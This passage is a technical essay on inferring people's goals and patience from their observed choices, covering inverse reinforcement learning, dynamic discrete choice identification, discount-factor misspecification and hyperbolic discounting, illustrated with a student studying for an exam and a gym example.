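This is discouraging for costs-first plans, because progress towards a goal is this kind of variable. But the result applies when the observer doesn't know how each person's progress responds to effort. A savings balance, for example, grows by what the person pays in, so the observer can calculate it.

Another approach assumes that the population consists of a few types and tries to recover how each type behaves and how common it is. Economists usually cite a 2009 result by Kasahara and Shimotsu, which needs three observations per person in its simplest form, and six if the types may also differ in how their circumstances change. Higgins and Jochmans (2023), in *Identification Of Mixtures Of Dynamic Discrete Choices*, argue that the six-observation version is not sufficient because it does not establish which types in different states are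 the same. An observer might learn how likely each of two types of student is to study on the first night, and on the third, without learning which first-night probability belongs with which third-night probability, and this would make it hard to reconstruct either type's plan.

Higgins and Jochmans's method matches the types by using the routes that lead from one state to another, and needs four consecutive observations. It can separate more types when the record is longer or more detailed. If the record shows only whether a person studied, four observations can separate at most two types, six can separate four, and eight can separate eight. More detail can make up for fewer observations. If the record distinguishes four situations instead of two, four observations can separate up to four types.

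However, their conditions require every state to have some route back to it that different types follow with different probabilities. A student who passes through the three nights once never returns to any of them, so the condition fails for that plan. It is more plausible for someone who works towards a new exam every term.

Bunting (2023), in *Continuous permanent unobserved heterogeneity in dynamic discrete choice models*, allows people to differ by degrees instead of falling into a few types, and also needs four observations per person. To do this, Bunting assumes that the observer knows the discount factor, that noise has the softmax form, and that a given action changes everyone's circumstances in the same way. The record must also include measured variables that affect people's payoffs and vary continuously, as wages do. Bunting applies the method to taxi drivers, who suit it because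 they frequently decide during a shift whether to carry on and the observer can see their earnings. Months of study for one exam provide much less of this variation.

All these counts are minimums that assume an unlimited number of people. A real observer with a few hundred records should want longer records.

### Records that end before the payoff

If a plan takes years, a record of four observations will usually end long before the payoff. Arcidiacono and Miller (2013) analyse records that stop before the agent's horizon in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models off Short Panels*. According to Bunting, such records are difficult to use because the choices in them also reflect payoffs that come after the record ends.

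Suppose the observer sees the original student on only the first two nights, knows γ and β, and sets the value of quitting to 0. Her margins are 4.58 and 6.2. The second margin is also the value of reaching the second night, so the reward for the first night is 4.58 − 0.9 × 6.2 = −1, which is correct. The reward for the second night is 6.2 − 0.9V, where V is the value of reaching the third night, but the record does not contain V. The second night's reward would be −1 if V is 8 and about 1 if V is 5.78.

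Arcidiacono and Miller prove that the number of values left free in this way is at most one less than the number of states people can be in just after the record ends. Here there are two such states, in the course and out of it, so one value is free. If students still in the course could be at any of ten levels of preparation, there would be eleven states and up to ten free values.

The observer could set V to 0 and treat the record as if it covered the whole plan. The second night would then be worth 6.2 to the student. If the record had stopped a night earlier, the same rule would have made the first night worth 4.58 instead of −1. Arcidiacono and Miller call this dependence on the length of the record a "crippling limitation".

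A milder remedy restricts the payoffs outside the record without setting them to zero. Bunting assumes that, after the record ends, people value their circumstances as they did in the last observed period, and that those circumstances keep changing by the same rules. This is reasonable for a worker whose job next year will be much like her job this year, but not for a costs-first plan whose payoff the observer doesn't know about. An observer who doesn't know about the exam would suppose that the third night is like the second and that nothing follows it. The observer would then infer that the student dislikes the first night and enjoys the second and third, which would be worth 3.26 each.

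The assumption works much better when the observer knows that an exam follows the third night. If the second and third nights cost 1, like the first, then V is 8 and the exam is worth 10. But the observer still has to know how much of the plan remains. If two nights remained instead of one, the same choices would imply an exam worth 12.2. V also includes the value of whatever follows the exam, so the exam may be worth 10 only because it leads to an internship.

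The other remedy is *finite dependence*. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) defines a model as having this property if two sequences of actions that begin differently lead to the same distribution of states after a finite number of periods. For the student, one sequence is to quit tonight and the other is to study tonight and quit tomorrow. Either way, she is out of the course by the day after tomorrow, and everything later, including the exam, is the same.

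The two sequences therefore differ only in the first night's reward and in what happens on the second night. She would prefer not to quit on the second night, but the observer can work out from her choice probabilities that night that quitting would lose her 6.2. By correcting for that loss, the observer recovered the correct first-night reward of −1 without any information about the exam.

Quitting is a *terminal* choice, which ends the problem. A *renewal* choice, which resets the situation, works the same way. The standard example is replacing a worn bus engine, after which the old engine's history no longer matters. Arcidiacono and Miller also describe a case in which only the order of the actions changes. A person can apply for a temporary job now and stay at home next period, or the other way round, and gain the same experience. If her chance of getting the job is 0.6 now and 0.5 next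 period, the later application adds less experience on average. They correct for this by giving the later application a weight of 1.2 and staying at home a weight of −0.2. These weights make the two futures cancel in the calculation, although no one could behave that way.

According to *Conditional Choice Probability Estimation of Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2024), only a limited class of models was previously known to have finite dependence. The paper generalises the property and finds that many more models have it within two periods, including some that economists had ruled out because their transitions were random.

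Finite dependence has a drawback for an observer who wants to know the goal, because it cancels out the distant future and so recovers the cost of the early steps but not the value of the payoff. It also relies on the value the observer assigns to quitting, and the shaped rewards showed that a different value can make the first night look enjoyable. Arcidiacono and Miller acknowledge that the value their method requires for such an action may conflict with what the researcher knows from other sources.

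Some predictions do not depend on filling these gaps. Arcidiacono and Miller (2020) show that short panels are enough to predict how people will respond to a temporary change in payoffs. If the library charges a fee worth 2 on the first night, the student's margin falls from 4.58 to 2.58, whatever the exam is worth to her. Such a record is generally not enough to predict how people will respond to a change in where their actions lead. Suppose the school lets students sit the exam straight after the second night. The student's margin that night would be 8 if the exam is worth 10 to her and 10 if it is worth 12.2, and the record of the first two nights fits both values. To tell which value is right, the observer needs to know how long the plan is or find a record in which only the future payoff changed.

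### Judgements of short clips

People can also judge behaviour instead of performing it. A rater watches two short clips and picks the better one, and an algorithm looks for rewards that explain many such choices. The clips are easy to collect, but a short clip of a costs-first plan will probably show a cost without the payoff, so the rater's choice depends on how she interprets "better".

Suppose one clip shows the student studying on the first night and the other shows her quitting. A rater who judges the reward within each clip prefers quitting, because it gives 0 and studying gives −1. A rater who judges the quality of the decision asks how far each action falls short of the best one available. Studying is the best action and quitting falls short of it by 4.58, so this rater prefers studying. With softmax choice and β = 1, the first rater picks the studying clip 27% of the time and the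 second picks it 99% of the time. The computer scientist W. Bradley Knox and his co-authors call the first standard *partial return* and the second *regret*.

If the raters judge decisions but the algorithm assumes they judge the rewards shown, it will infer the rewards of the earlier agent who has no goal and hates to quit. These rewards would explain the raters' choices, but an agent trained on them would keep studying after the school had cancelled the exam. Conversely, if the raters judge the rewards shown but the algorithm assumes they judge decisions, it will infer that quitting was the right choice and that the exam cannot be worth the effort.

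Lengthening the clip brings the two standards into agreement only once the clip includes the exam. A clip of the student studying has a return of −1 after one night, −1.9 after two and −2.71 after three, so a rater who judges by the rewards shown likes it less as it gets longer. When the clip also includes the exam, its return rises to 4.58, the same margin over quitting as on the regret standard.

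Observers can avoid some of this confusion by telling raters which standard to use and what lies ahead for the student. They should also have raters compare clips that start on the same night. If one clip starts on the first night and the other on the third, a rater may favour one student just because she ends up closer to her exam.

Even with careful instructions, a rater's answers may reflect the rater's own goals instead of the student's. A rater who thinks exams are important may approve of studying even when the student does not care about the result. If the observer can ask the student, she is the best person to judge clips of her own evenings. Other raters have to guess what she wants from what she does, and they may think she likes the work when she is pursuing a distant goal, as easily as an algorithm can.

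## Setting how far ahead the agent looks

Steinhardt and Evans's example of 99 days of boring work for a payoff on day 100 shows how much can depend on the discount factor. Suppose each day of work costs 1 and quitting is worth 0. From the first day, a payoff of G is worth γ⁹⁹G, and the work costs 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁹⁸, which adds up to (1 − γ⁹⁹)/(1 − γ). A person who never errs starts only if the payoff outweighs the work:

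G > (1 − γ⁹⁹) / ((1 − γ)γ⁹⁹)

| Discount factor per day | Smallest payoff that justifies starting |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 104 |
| 0.99 | 170 |
| 0.95 | 3,190 |
| 0.9 | 339,000 |

Suppose the payoff is worth 200 to her and her discount factor is 0.99, so she starts. An observer who assumes 0.95 must conclude that she values the payoff at more than 3,190, about 16 times the true value. If the observer thinks no payoff could be worth that much to her, they must instead conclude that she hardly minds the work.

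A discount factor applies to one step, so its meaning depends on how long a step is. A factor of 0.95 per year is about 0.99986 per day, which puts the threshold at 99.7. An observer who uses 0.95 from a study of yearly choices in a model with daily steps will overestimate the threshold by a factor of 32.

Risk can also look like impatience to an observer who overlooks it. If there is a 1% chance each day that the plan will collapse and leave her with nothing, she weighs the future as if her discount factor were 1% lower. With a true factor of 0.999, she then needs a payoff of 181 instead of 104.

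The threshold falls as she gets closer to the payoff. At 0.95 it is 240 with 50 days of work left and 8.6 with a week left. At 0.99 it is 7.3 with a week left, so an observer who sees only the final week can infer much the same thing whichever of the two factors they assume, but only that the payoff is worth more than seven or eight days of work.

### How much harm a small error can do

The table assumes that the observer knows what the work costs. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, consider an observer who knows nothing about the rewards beforehand. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, where both rank all policies in the same order, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. They first remove differences that do not affect the ranking, such as potential shaping and overall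 scale.

Skalse and Abate prove that if the observer assumes a discount factor even slightly different from the agent's, the inferred reward function is not guaranteed to be within 0.5 of the true one. An error of 0.5 is large, since two reward functions with nothing in common are about 0.7 apart. The result holds for every behavioural model that potential shaping leaves unchanged, including perfect optimality and softmax, and for every environment in which actions affect what happens next.

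The third night before the student's exam shows how a tiny error can have such a large effect. Her margin for studying that night is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8. Suppose the exam is worth 1,000 to another student, who can take a job worth 891 if she quits tonight. Her margin is also −1 + 0.9 × 1,000 − 891 = 8, so she is as likely to study as the first student.

An observer who knows what the exam and the job are worth to her, but assumes a discount factor of 0.89, will calculate the reward for studying as 8 + 891 − 890 = 9, so she seems to love studying. The same mistake about the original student gives −0.9, which is nearly right. In both cases the error is 0.01 times the value of the exam, so we can make it as large as we like by raising the values of the exam and the job together.

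This is a worst-case result, because a single reward function of this kind is enough to break the guarantee. Skalse and Abate suggest that an observer may avoid the problem by considering fewer reward functions, as long as the true one is among them. If the observer has good reason to think that the student isn't choosing between two huge and nearly equal rewards, assuming 0.89 instead of 0.9 does little harm on a three-night plan. On a long plan, the harm builds up even without such rewards. Over 99 days, assuming 0.98 instead of 0.99 raises the threshold from 170 to 320.

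They find the same fragility when the observer is slightly wrong about the transition function, such as when it overlooks the risk of collapse. A wrong value for β is harmless by comparison because it changes only the scale of the inferred rewards.

Even with the right discount factor, a small error in measuring behaviour can lead to a large error in the inferred rewards. If very little is at stake, a student who slightly prefers studying and one who slightly prefers quitting both study on about half their nights, although they want opposite things. For this reason, as Skalse and Abate show, the problem arises in every behavioural model in which choices vary smoothly with rewards. To infer someone's patience from her choices, an observer therefore needs choices in which the future clearly matters to her.

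### Which choices reveal patience

For any discount factor below 1, some set of rewards fits the observed choices perfectly, as we saw when we traded patience for reward in the student example. Abbring and Daljord (2019), in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, credit this result to the econometricians John Rust (1994) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Abbring and Daljord add that researchers usually respond by fixing the discount factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, or by assuming a convenient formula for the rewards. Neither approach has much justification, given that estimates of patience, as they note, vary widely between populations and kinds of choice.

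A better way is to find something that changes a person's future without changing what she gets now. The student's first two nights have the same immediate reward but lead to different futures, which is how the observer worked out her discount factor earlier. Her margin rose by 1.62 when the value of the future rose by 1.8, a ratio of 0.9.

Economists call the assumption that the two nights cost the same an *exclusion restriction*, because it excludes whatever changes the future from affecting the present reward. Abbring and Daljord describe two applied cases. In an American drug insurance scheme, patients paid 25% of the cost of their medicines until the year's total reached $2,510, and then the full cost up to $5,726. A patient who ignores the future cuts back only after reaching $2,510, but one who looks ahead cuts back earlier if she is close to that total late in the year. In a petrol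 loyalty scheme, customers bought more often as they approached a reward. If a tank of petrol is equally useful whatever the customer's points total, the increase shows how much she discounts the reward.

The loyalty scheme resembles a costs-first plan and carries the same risk as the pooled student records. Frequent buyers reach high totals sooner, so the observer has to account for lasting differences between customers.

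Abbring and Daljord turn the exclusion restriction into an equation whose only unknown is the discount factor. Suppose a person chooses between working and resting, and x₁ and x₂ are two situations in which work is equally pleasant or unpleasant. Let p(x) be her probability of working in situation x and q(x) her probability of resting, and set the reward for resting to 0. With softmax choice and β = 1, the equation is

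ln[p(x₁)/q(x₁)] − ln[p(x₂)/q(x₂)] = γ × D × (m + γTm + γ²T²m + …)

The left side is the difference between her log odds of working in the two situations, which the observer can calculate from the record. On the right, D measures how much more her choice tonight affects tomorrow's situation in x₁ than in x₂. For each possible next situation, it is the probability after working minus the probability after resting in x₁, minus the same difference in x₂.

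The series in the last bracket gives the value of each situation she might reach. The term m is −ln q(x), the amount she would lose if she had to rest in situation x regardless of her mood. This loss is almost zero if she nearly always rests there, and it grows as she rests less often. T contains the transition probabilities when she rests. The series adds up these losses along the path of someone who rests forever, and the total is the value of being free to choose instead. All of these quantities come from the record except γ.

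An example in the same paper applies the equation to a small plan in which costs come before rewards. A worker can be a novice, a learner or seasoned. Working has a reward of −0.5 for novices and learners and 0.5 for seasoned workers. A period of work moves her up a level with probability 0.75, and a period of shirking moves her down a level with probability 0.5. Her discount factor is 0.8. With these values, novices work 44% of the time, learners 56% and seasoned workers 71%.

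Novices and learners dislike the work equally, so learners must be working more because of its future consequences. They are one step from the higher reward and could lose experience if they shirk. The two groups' log odds of working differ by 0.49, and only a discount factor of 0.8 solves the equation. An observer who assumed that workers ignore the future would take the log odds as the rewards, about −0.25, 0.24 and 0.88, and conclude that learners enjoy the work.

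The answer assumes that the two groups dislike the work equally. Suppose the choices are the same but learners find the work 0.1 less unpleasant than novices do. Accounting for that difference gives a discount factor of about 0.72. The rewards hardly change, at roughly −0.46, −0.36 and 0.57, so an observer who wrongly assumed equal dislike would still see that the costs come first. The mistake matters little here only because the payoff is a couple of steps away. On a plan of 99 steps, the difference between 0.72 and 0.8 would change the implied payoff enormously.

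### Why one comparison may not be enough

Abbring and Daljord show that an exclusion restriction may leave several possible discount factors, though applied economists often assume it leaves only one. A person may respond to a change in her future because she cares a lot about a small change or a little about a large one, and the size of the change depends on the discount factor through the series in the equation. In one of their examples, with three situations and two actions, 0.34 and 0.95 both solve the equation. A reward ten steps away keeps 60% of its value at 0.95 and about 0.002% at 0.34, so an observer left with these two values doesn't know whether the person could be following a long plan.

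They prove that the possible values are isolated points and that only finitely many lie below any limit short of 1, such as 0.999. This holds if the person's log odds differ between the two situations, or if working would matter more in one situation than in the other to someone who valued only the next step. The observer can therefore search the whole range and list the solutions.

Finite dependence means that two courses of action can lead back to the same future, which reduces the number of possible solutions. If the person's choice tonight stops mattering after she has rested for one more period, there is at most one solution. If it takes three periods, there are at most three. The student can quit for good, so her case has only one. When a plan has a deadline, the number of solutions is at most the number of periods between the earlier of the two choices and the deadline, so comparisons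 near the end of a plan are the easiest to interpret.

A second exclusion restriction can also help narrow down the discount factor. If one comparison allows 0.34 and 0.95 and another allows 0.6 and 0.95, the discount factor is 0.95. If the two comparisons have no value in common, or if either has no solution, at least one assumption is wrong. Being able to detect such errors is an advantage over guessing the discount factor, since choices alone can never show that the guess is wrong.

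But some records contain no information about patience. Abbring and Daljord give the example of firms that can enter and leave a market without cost. Such a firm only needs to consider this period's profit, so it makes the same choices whatever its discount factor. Similarly, if a student could do equally well in the exam without studying, we couldn't infer how she values the future from how she spends her evenings.

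The method also depends on the assumed distribution of passing moods. Abbring and Daljord report earlier work showing that if the observer allows any smooth distribution instead of the softmax one, every discount factor from 0 to 1 becomes possible again. The equation further assumes that people discount at a constant rate, which would be false if they discount hyperbolically.

### People who share a goal but differ in patience

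An observer who can't find two comparable situations may be able to compare people instead. Two students with the same tastes and known discount factors were enough to recover the value of the exam on the third night. If their discount factors are unknown, the observer needs more students and more than one night.

Suppose three students have the same tastes but discount factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The observer does not know these factors, the cost of either night or the value of the exam, but knows that quitting is worth 0 and has enough records to measure the margins exactly.

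| | Patient student | Her classmate | The least patient student |
|---|---|---|---|
| True discount factor | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Margin for studying on night 3 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Margin for studying on night 2 | 6.2 | 1 | −0.4 |

If the observer sees only the first two students, the true rewards fit their behaviour, but so do many others. For example, the exam could be worth 8, the third night 1.6 and the second night −0.2, with discount factors of 0.8 and 0.3. The observer would then believe that both students enjoy the last night of work.

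The least patient student's margins rule this out. Her margin of 2 on the third night would imply a discount factor of 0.05, which would make her margin on the second night −0.1 instead of −0.4. Only the true values fit all six margins. But she studies 47.5% of the time at a margin of −0.1 and 40.1% at −0.4, so the observer would need a few hundred of her second nights to tell the two margins apart.

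If the observer saw only the third night, adding more students would not help. Each student adds one margin and one unknown discount factor, so the observer could stretch or shift all the discount factors together and still fit the data. Observing the second night as well helps because a student's patience affects that night's value in two ways. It changes how much weight she gives to the third night and how much the third night is worth to her.

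*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* tests this idea on three small artificial tasks. In one, agents choose between a small reward nearby and a large one far away. In another, they weigh a large reward against the risk of falling off a cliff. In the third, the toy domain, they trade the size of a reward against the chance of getting it. Each task has three experts with the same rewards but different discount factors. The researchers tried every combination of discount factors in steps of 0.01, and only the true combination allowed any reward function to reproduce all three policies.

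With only two experts in the toy domain, every pair of discount factors fitted, so an observer who had fixed the discount factors in advance could not have spotted the roughly 40% of reward functions that transferred badly.

More experts help because each one adds more equations than unknowns. If the reward depends only on the state, as the paper assumes, each expert adds one equation for every action in every state, but only one unknown per state, the value of that state to that expert. Having more equations than unknowns isn't always enough, though. The toy domain had more equations than unknowns even with two experts, so some of its equations must have repeated information already in the others.

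These tests used the experts' exact policies. An observer with a limited record of behaviour has to accept any reward function that comes close enough, so more combinations of discount factors will fit, according to the paper. When the experts never err, even exact policies may not be enough to recover the discount factors. In the toy domain, the paper's algorithm for such experts estimated discount factors of about 0, 0.35 and 1. These estimates ranked the experts correctly by patience but did not match the true values.

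The paper also warns against a common way of fitting the rewards, which is to choose those that maximise the discounted sum of the observed actions' log-probabilities. This works when the discount factor is fixed. If the algorithm can also change the discount factor, it can increase the sum by lowering that factor, because log-probabilities are negative and a lower factor gives later ones less weight. This biases the estimate towards impatience, which is the wrong direction if the observer is looking for a distant goal.

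### When a shorter horizon predicts better

Even if the observer knows the true discount factor, a lower one may predict behaviour more accurately. Xu and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. With a long horizon, small changes in the rewards can produce many different policies, and some of these will match a small record of behaviour by luck. A shorter horizon allows fewer policies, so a chance match is less likely.

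They express the trade-off as a bound on how much worse the model's policy can be than the expert's:

loss ≤ 2R/(1 − γ̂)² × √(ln(S × Π/δ)/(2N)) + R(γ₀ − γ̂)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ̂))

Here γ₀ is the true discount factor, γ̂ the assumed one, R the largest possible reward, S the number of states and N the number of observed choices. Π is the number of policies that could be best at the assumed discount factor, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The loss is the largest gap in value from any state, calculated with the true rewards and discount factor.

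The first term is the error from having too few observations. It grows with γ̂ because both 1/(1 − γ̂)² and the number of policies increase. The second term is the error from looking less far ahead than the expert, and it falls to 0 when γ̂ reaches γ₀. The best assumed value may therefore lie between 0 and γ₀.

The bound is too loose to show where a shorter horizon helps. With a true discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and R, no policy can lose more than 100R, but the bound's second term alone is 90R when the assumed factor is 0.9 and 80R when it is 0.95. The evidence that a shorter horizon helps comes mainly from the experiments.

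Xu and colleagues used four tasks with a true discount factor of 0.99. Two were grids of 100 and 225 cells with rewards at a few goals. The other two had rewards in many places, and these rewards depended on nearby objects. For ten random versions of each task, they ran two standard IRL algorithms with a range of assumed discount factors and counted the states where the resulting policy's action differed from the expert's.

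When data were scarce, the number of errors usually fell as the assumed discount factor rose, reached a minimum and then increased sharply. The best discount factor was below 0.99 in all four tasks and with every amount of data. It was fairly high with very few observations, because a model needs to look ahead to guess what the expert would do in states the data don't cover. It fell with moderate amounts of data, when overfitting became the main problem, and rose again when there was enough data to support a longer horizon.

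An observer can find a good discount factor by cross-validation. Xu and colleagues tried 20 discount factors, fitting the rewards to 80% of the observed choices for each, and kept the one that best predicted the remaining 20%. The resulting policies were almost as accurate as those from the best discount factor in hindsight, and more accurate than those from the true discount factor.

### When a shorter horizon erases the goal

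The scores in these experiments measure how well a model predicts actions, not whether it has recovered the rewards. When costs come before rewards, a model can predict the actions perfectly and still have the rewards wrong. With plenty of data, one of the algorithms made few errors even at very low discount factors, because it could match the expert's actions one state at a time. In the student example, an agent with a discount factor of 0 who hates quitting chooses exactly as the patient student does. Cross-validation in the same surroundings could favour that explanation, and the observer would then leave the exam out of their account of what she wants.

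A short horizon was also less of a problem in these tasks than it would be in a plan whose costs come first. In the two grids, the agent lost nothing by walking towards a goal. With a lower discount factor it might choose a nearer goal, but it had no reason to stay where it was. The distances were also short, since any two cells of the smaller grid are at most 18 moves apart if the agent moves one cell at a time.

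The theory requires rewards of at least 0. An observer can meet this condition by adding a constant to the reward at every step, including those after quitting. But the largest possible reward, R, then has to cover the whole range from the cost to the payoff. For the worker who values her payoff at 200 and each day's work at −1, R becomes 201, and the bound is a large multiple of that. Her plan is worth only about 11 to her on the first day, so the observer cannot tell from the bound whether the model has missed the plan.

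The claim that a shorter horizon leaves fewer policies has a more serious limitation. Xu and colleagues count only one possible policy when the discount factor is 0, which is true if the observer already knows which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. If quitting always gives a higher immediate reward than studying, an agent who ignores the future can only quit. But when the work comes before the reward, the observer often wants to know whether the work itself is pleasant. If either action could be the more pleasant one, every policy is possible at a discount factor of 0, and shortening the horizon doesn't rule any out.

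When the observer does know the costs, we can calculate when a shorter horizon would remove the goal. A payoff of G justifies at most n days of work at a cost of 1 a day, where

n < ln(1 + (1 − γ)G) / (−ln γ)

| Assumed discount factor per day | Longest plan worth starting for a payoff of 200 |
|---|---|
| 0.999 | 182 days |
| 0.99 | 109 days |
| 0.95 | 46 days |
| 0.9 | 28 days |

With a discount factor of 0.95, a model with the correct costs and payoff predicts that the worker will never start her 99 days. To fit her behaviour, an algorithm has to change the rewards. If it keeps the payoff at 200, it has to infer a daily cost of no more than about 0.06. The inferred rewards may then predict her actions well, but they greatly understate the sacrifice her plan demands.

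A fixed horizon is more restrictive than a low discount factor. If the model looks exactly 30 days ahead, the payoff on day 100 has no effect before day 70, however large it is. The algorithm can then explain her work on the first 69 days only by assigning a reward to the work itself or a penalty to quitting.

A shorter horizon does less damage when a plan has milestones that the person values in themselves, since the next milestone can still fall within the horizon. It may also be better for an observer who only wants to predict what someone will do next in the same surroundings. But an observer who wants to know the person's goal should not choose the horizon by predictive accuracy alone.

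If no suitable comparison between situations or people is available, the observer can still use a range of discount factors and see how much the conclusion changes. For the 99-day plan, the payoff must be worth at least 104 days of work if the daily discount factor is 0.999, and at least 320 if it is 0.98. At 0.95, the minimum rises to 3,190, so evidence that rules out low discount factors narrows the answer most.

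## Allowing for procrastination and abandoned plans

The calculations so far assume that someone who thinks a plan is worthwhile will carry it out, apart from the occasional slip. To allow for people who put off or abandon plans that matter to them, the observer needs a model in which people can fail to act on what they want for reasons other than random noise.

### Preferences that reverse as time passes

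The most common model of this kind replaces the exponential discounting used so far, which applies the same factor γ at every step, with *hyperbolic discounting*. This gives a reward at delay t a weight of 1/(1 + kt), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1, the first step of delay halves the value of a reward, but going from 30 steps to 31 lowers it by only about 3%.

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, describe a typical result. People offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31 days usually choose the $110, but thirty days later, when they could have the $100 at once, some of them take it. A hyperbolic discounter switches in this way if k is above 0.1 per day. An exponential discounter never does, because she compares 100 with 110γ on both occasions.

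Preferences are *time-inconsistent* if they can reverse merely because time has passed. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, cite a proof that every form of discounting except the exponential one can produce such reversals. They illustrate this with a person deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and the later benefit +30, while going home is worth 0 at any point. Her discount weights are 1/(1 + t). Before she joins, the full plan is worth

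−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

so she joins. Once she is a member, the exercise is immediate and the benefit is one step away. The rest of the plan is now worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home.

An exponential discounter who chooses without noise would never join and then leave. Joining and leaving costs her 1, so she joins only if γ(−16 + 30γ) is at least 1. Then −16 + 30γ, the value to her of exercising once she is a member, is positive, so she exercises. With these rewards, she completes the plan if γ is above about 0.59 and otherwise never joins.

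An observer who assumes exponential discounting therefore has to treat one of her two choices as a slip. Suppose the observer assumes γ is 0.9 and β is 1. If the benefit is worth 30 to her, she almost certainly joins, but the probability that she then leaves is about 0.00002. If it is worth nothing, she joins by mistake with probability 0.27 and then almost certainly leaves. Joining and then leaving is therefore about 16,000 times as likely if the benefit is worth nothing to her as if it is worth 30. Under the hyperbolic model with the same noise, if the benefit is worth 30, she joins with probability 0.73 and then leaves with probability 0.73. That makes the same two choices twice as likely as they would be if the benefit were worth nothing.

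An observer can learn more from an abandoned plan than from a completed one. If she chooses without noise and k is 1, she joins only if the benefit is worth more than 27 and leaves only if it is worth less than 32, so joining and then leaving shows that it is worth between 27 and 32. If she had exercised, the observer would know only that it was worth at least 32. These limits depend on k.

| k | She joins if the benefit is worth more than | She leaves if it is worth less than |
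|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 24 |
| 1 | 27 | 32 |
| 2 | 31.7 | 48 |

If k is below about 0.4, no benefit would make her join and then leave.

### People who foresee their own reversals

The woman who joins and leaves doesn't expect to change her mind. Skalse and Abate call such a person *naïve*. At each step she makes the plan that looks best and takes its first action, without asking whether she will stick to it. A *sophisticated* person foresees her reversals and plans around them. She knows she would go home after joining, which would leave her with −1, so she never joins. A *resolute* person keeps to the preferences she had at the start, so she joins and exercises. All three have the same rewards and discount weights, and with exponential discounting they would all behave the same way.

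The sophisticated person is the hardest of the three to interpret, because she behaves just like someone who has no interest in getting fit. An observer might learn more by seeing how she responds to a penalty. Suppose the gym charges members a fee worth 2 if they leave without exercising. As a member, she would exercise, because exercising is worth −1 to her at that point and leaving is worth −2. She foresees this, so joining is worth 1 to her and she joins. An exponential discounter never gains from such a fee. Someone who stays away from an ordinary gym but joins this one probably wants the benefit and doesn't trust herself to exercise without the penalty.

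Sophisticated agents can also take puzzling detours. In a simulation by Shah and colleagues, agents cross a grid towards a large reward and pass a smaller one on the way. The naïve agent gets close to the smaller reward, gives in to it and stays there. The sophisticated agent avoids it by taking a longer, more dangerous route. An observer who assumed that this agent was rational might conclude that it disliked the smaller reward.

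### A paper written on the last day

Steinhardt and Evans simulated an observer who overlooks procrastination. Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Each day she can work, at a cost of 1, or relax, at no cost. If she works, she later gets a reward R, minus a tiny amount that grows with each day she waits. She relaxes for eight days and does the task on the ninth. The observer knows the cost of working and tries to infer R.

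Steinhardt and Evans compared two models of Alice's behaviour. In the "optimal" model, she chooses by softmax, and the observer has to infer how noisy her choices are. The other model also allows for hyperbolic discounting, to an unknown degree.

After Alice has relaxed for six days, an observer with the optimal model is very confident that the task isn't worth the work to her. If it were, working today would always be slightly better than waiting, so under softmax she would relax with probability at most 1/2 each day, and the probability of her relaxing on all six days would be at most 1 in 64. If the task isn't worth the work to her and she rarely errs, she would almost certainly relax on all six.

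When Alice finally does the task, this observer's estimate of R jumps back to slightly above its starting value. According to Steinhardt and Evans, this is because noise is now the model's best explanation for the whole sequence. Suppose the task is worth nothing to her and β is 10. She is then almost certain to relax for the first eight days, but the probability that she works on the ninth is only about 0.00005. If she chooses at random, any particular sequence of nine choices has a probability of (1/2)⁹, or about 0.002, which is about 40 times higher. Random choices don't depend on what the task is worth, so the observer learns nothing about R from them and is left with the prior.

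An observer who allows for hyperbolic discounting never becomes confident that Alice doesn't care. To see why, suppose that k is 1, the reward is worth 2.6 and it arrives the day after she does the work. (The tiny cost of waiting makes no difference here.)

| When she does the task | What the plan is worth to her today |
|---|---|
| Today | −1 + 2.6/2 = 0.30 |
| Tomorrow | −1/2 + 2.6/3 = 0.37 |
| In two days | −1/3 + 2.6/4 = 0.32 |
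| In three days | −1/4 + 2.6/5 = 0.27 |
| Never | 0 |

If Alice is naïve, she decides each day to do the work tomorrow. On the ninth day, her only alternative is never to do it, so she does it then.

A sophisticated Alice knows that she would work on day nine, so on days seven and eight she would rather wait. On day six, waiting would mean a three-day delay, which is worse for her than working at once, so she would work. By the same reasoning, she would wait on days four and five and work on day three. She therefore finishes on day three, although she wants the reward no more than the naïve Alice does.

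### What a procrastinator's choices can reveal

An observer who knows that someone discounts hyperbolically still has to infer what she wants. Skalse and Abate worked out how much the observer could learn from unlimited records of her behaviour. They assume that every episode ends within a fixed number of steps, because hyperbolic weights add up to infinity over an endless one. They also assume that she chooses actions by applying softmax to naïve, sophisticated or resolute Q-values, and that the observer knows the environment, the discount weights and the amount of noise.

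For naïve and sophisticated people, Skalse and Abate prove that the observer can recover the reward function up to a modified form of potential shaping. As before, shaping shifts the Q-values of all the actions in a state by the same amount. But the simple shaping formula no longer works, and which reward functions fit equally well now depends on the environment, so two that fit equally well in one environment may lead to different predictions in another. They leave the exact result for resolute people open, because a resolute person's choice in a given state can depend on how long she took to reach it.

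They also claim that IRL generally can't identify the best policy for such people, where "best" means optimal under exponential discounting, which these people don't use. We can use the method in their proof to construct a second set of rewards for the gym, by adding 12 to the reward for joining and subtracting 24 from the reward for each of a member's two options.

| | Original rewards | Altered rewards |
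|---|---|---|
| Joining | −1 | 11 |
| Exercising | −16 | −40 |
| Later benefit | 30 | 30 |
| Going home after joining | 0 | −24 |
| Full plan before joining, hyperbolic weights | 1 | 1 |
| Exercising compared with leaving, hyperbolic weights | −1 | −1 |
| Full plan before joining, γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −0.7 |

Never joining is worth 0 in both cases. A hyperbolic discounter behaves identically under the two sets of rewards, whether she is naïve or sophisticated. But an adviser who applied a discount factor of 0.9 would tell her to join and exercise under the first set and to stay at home under the second.

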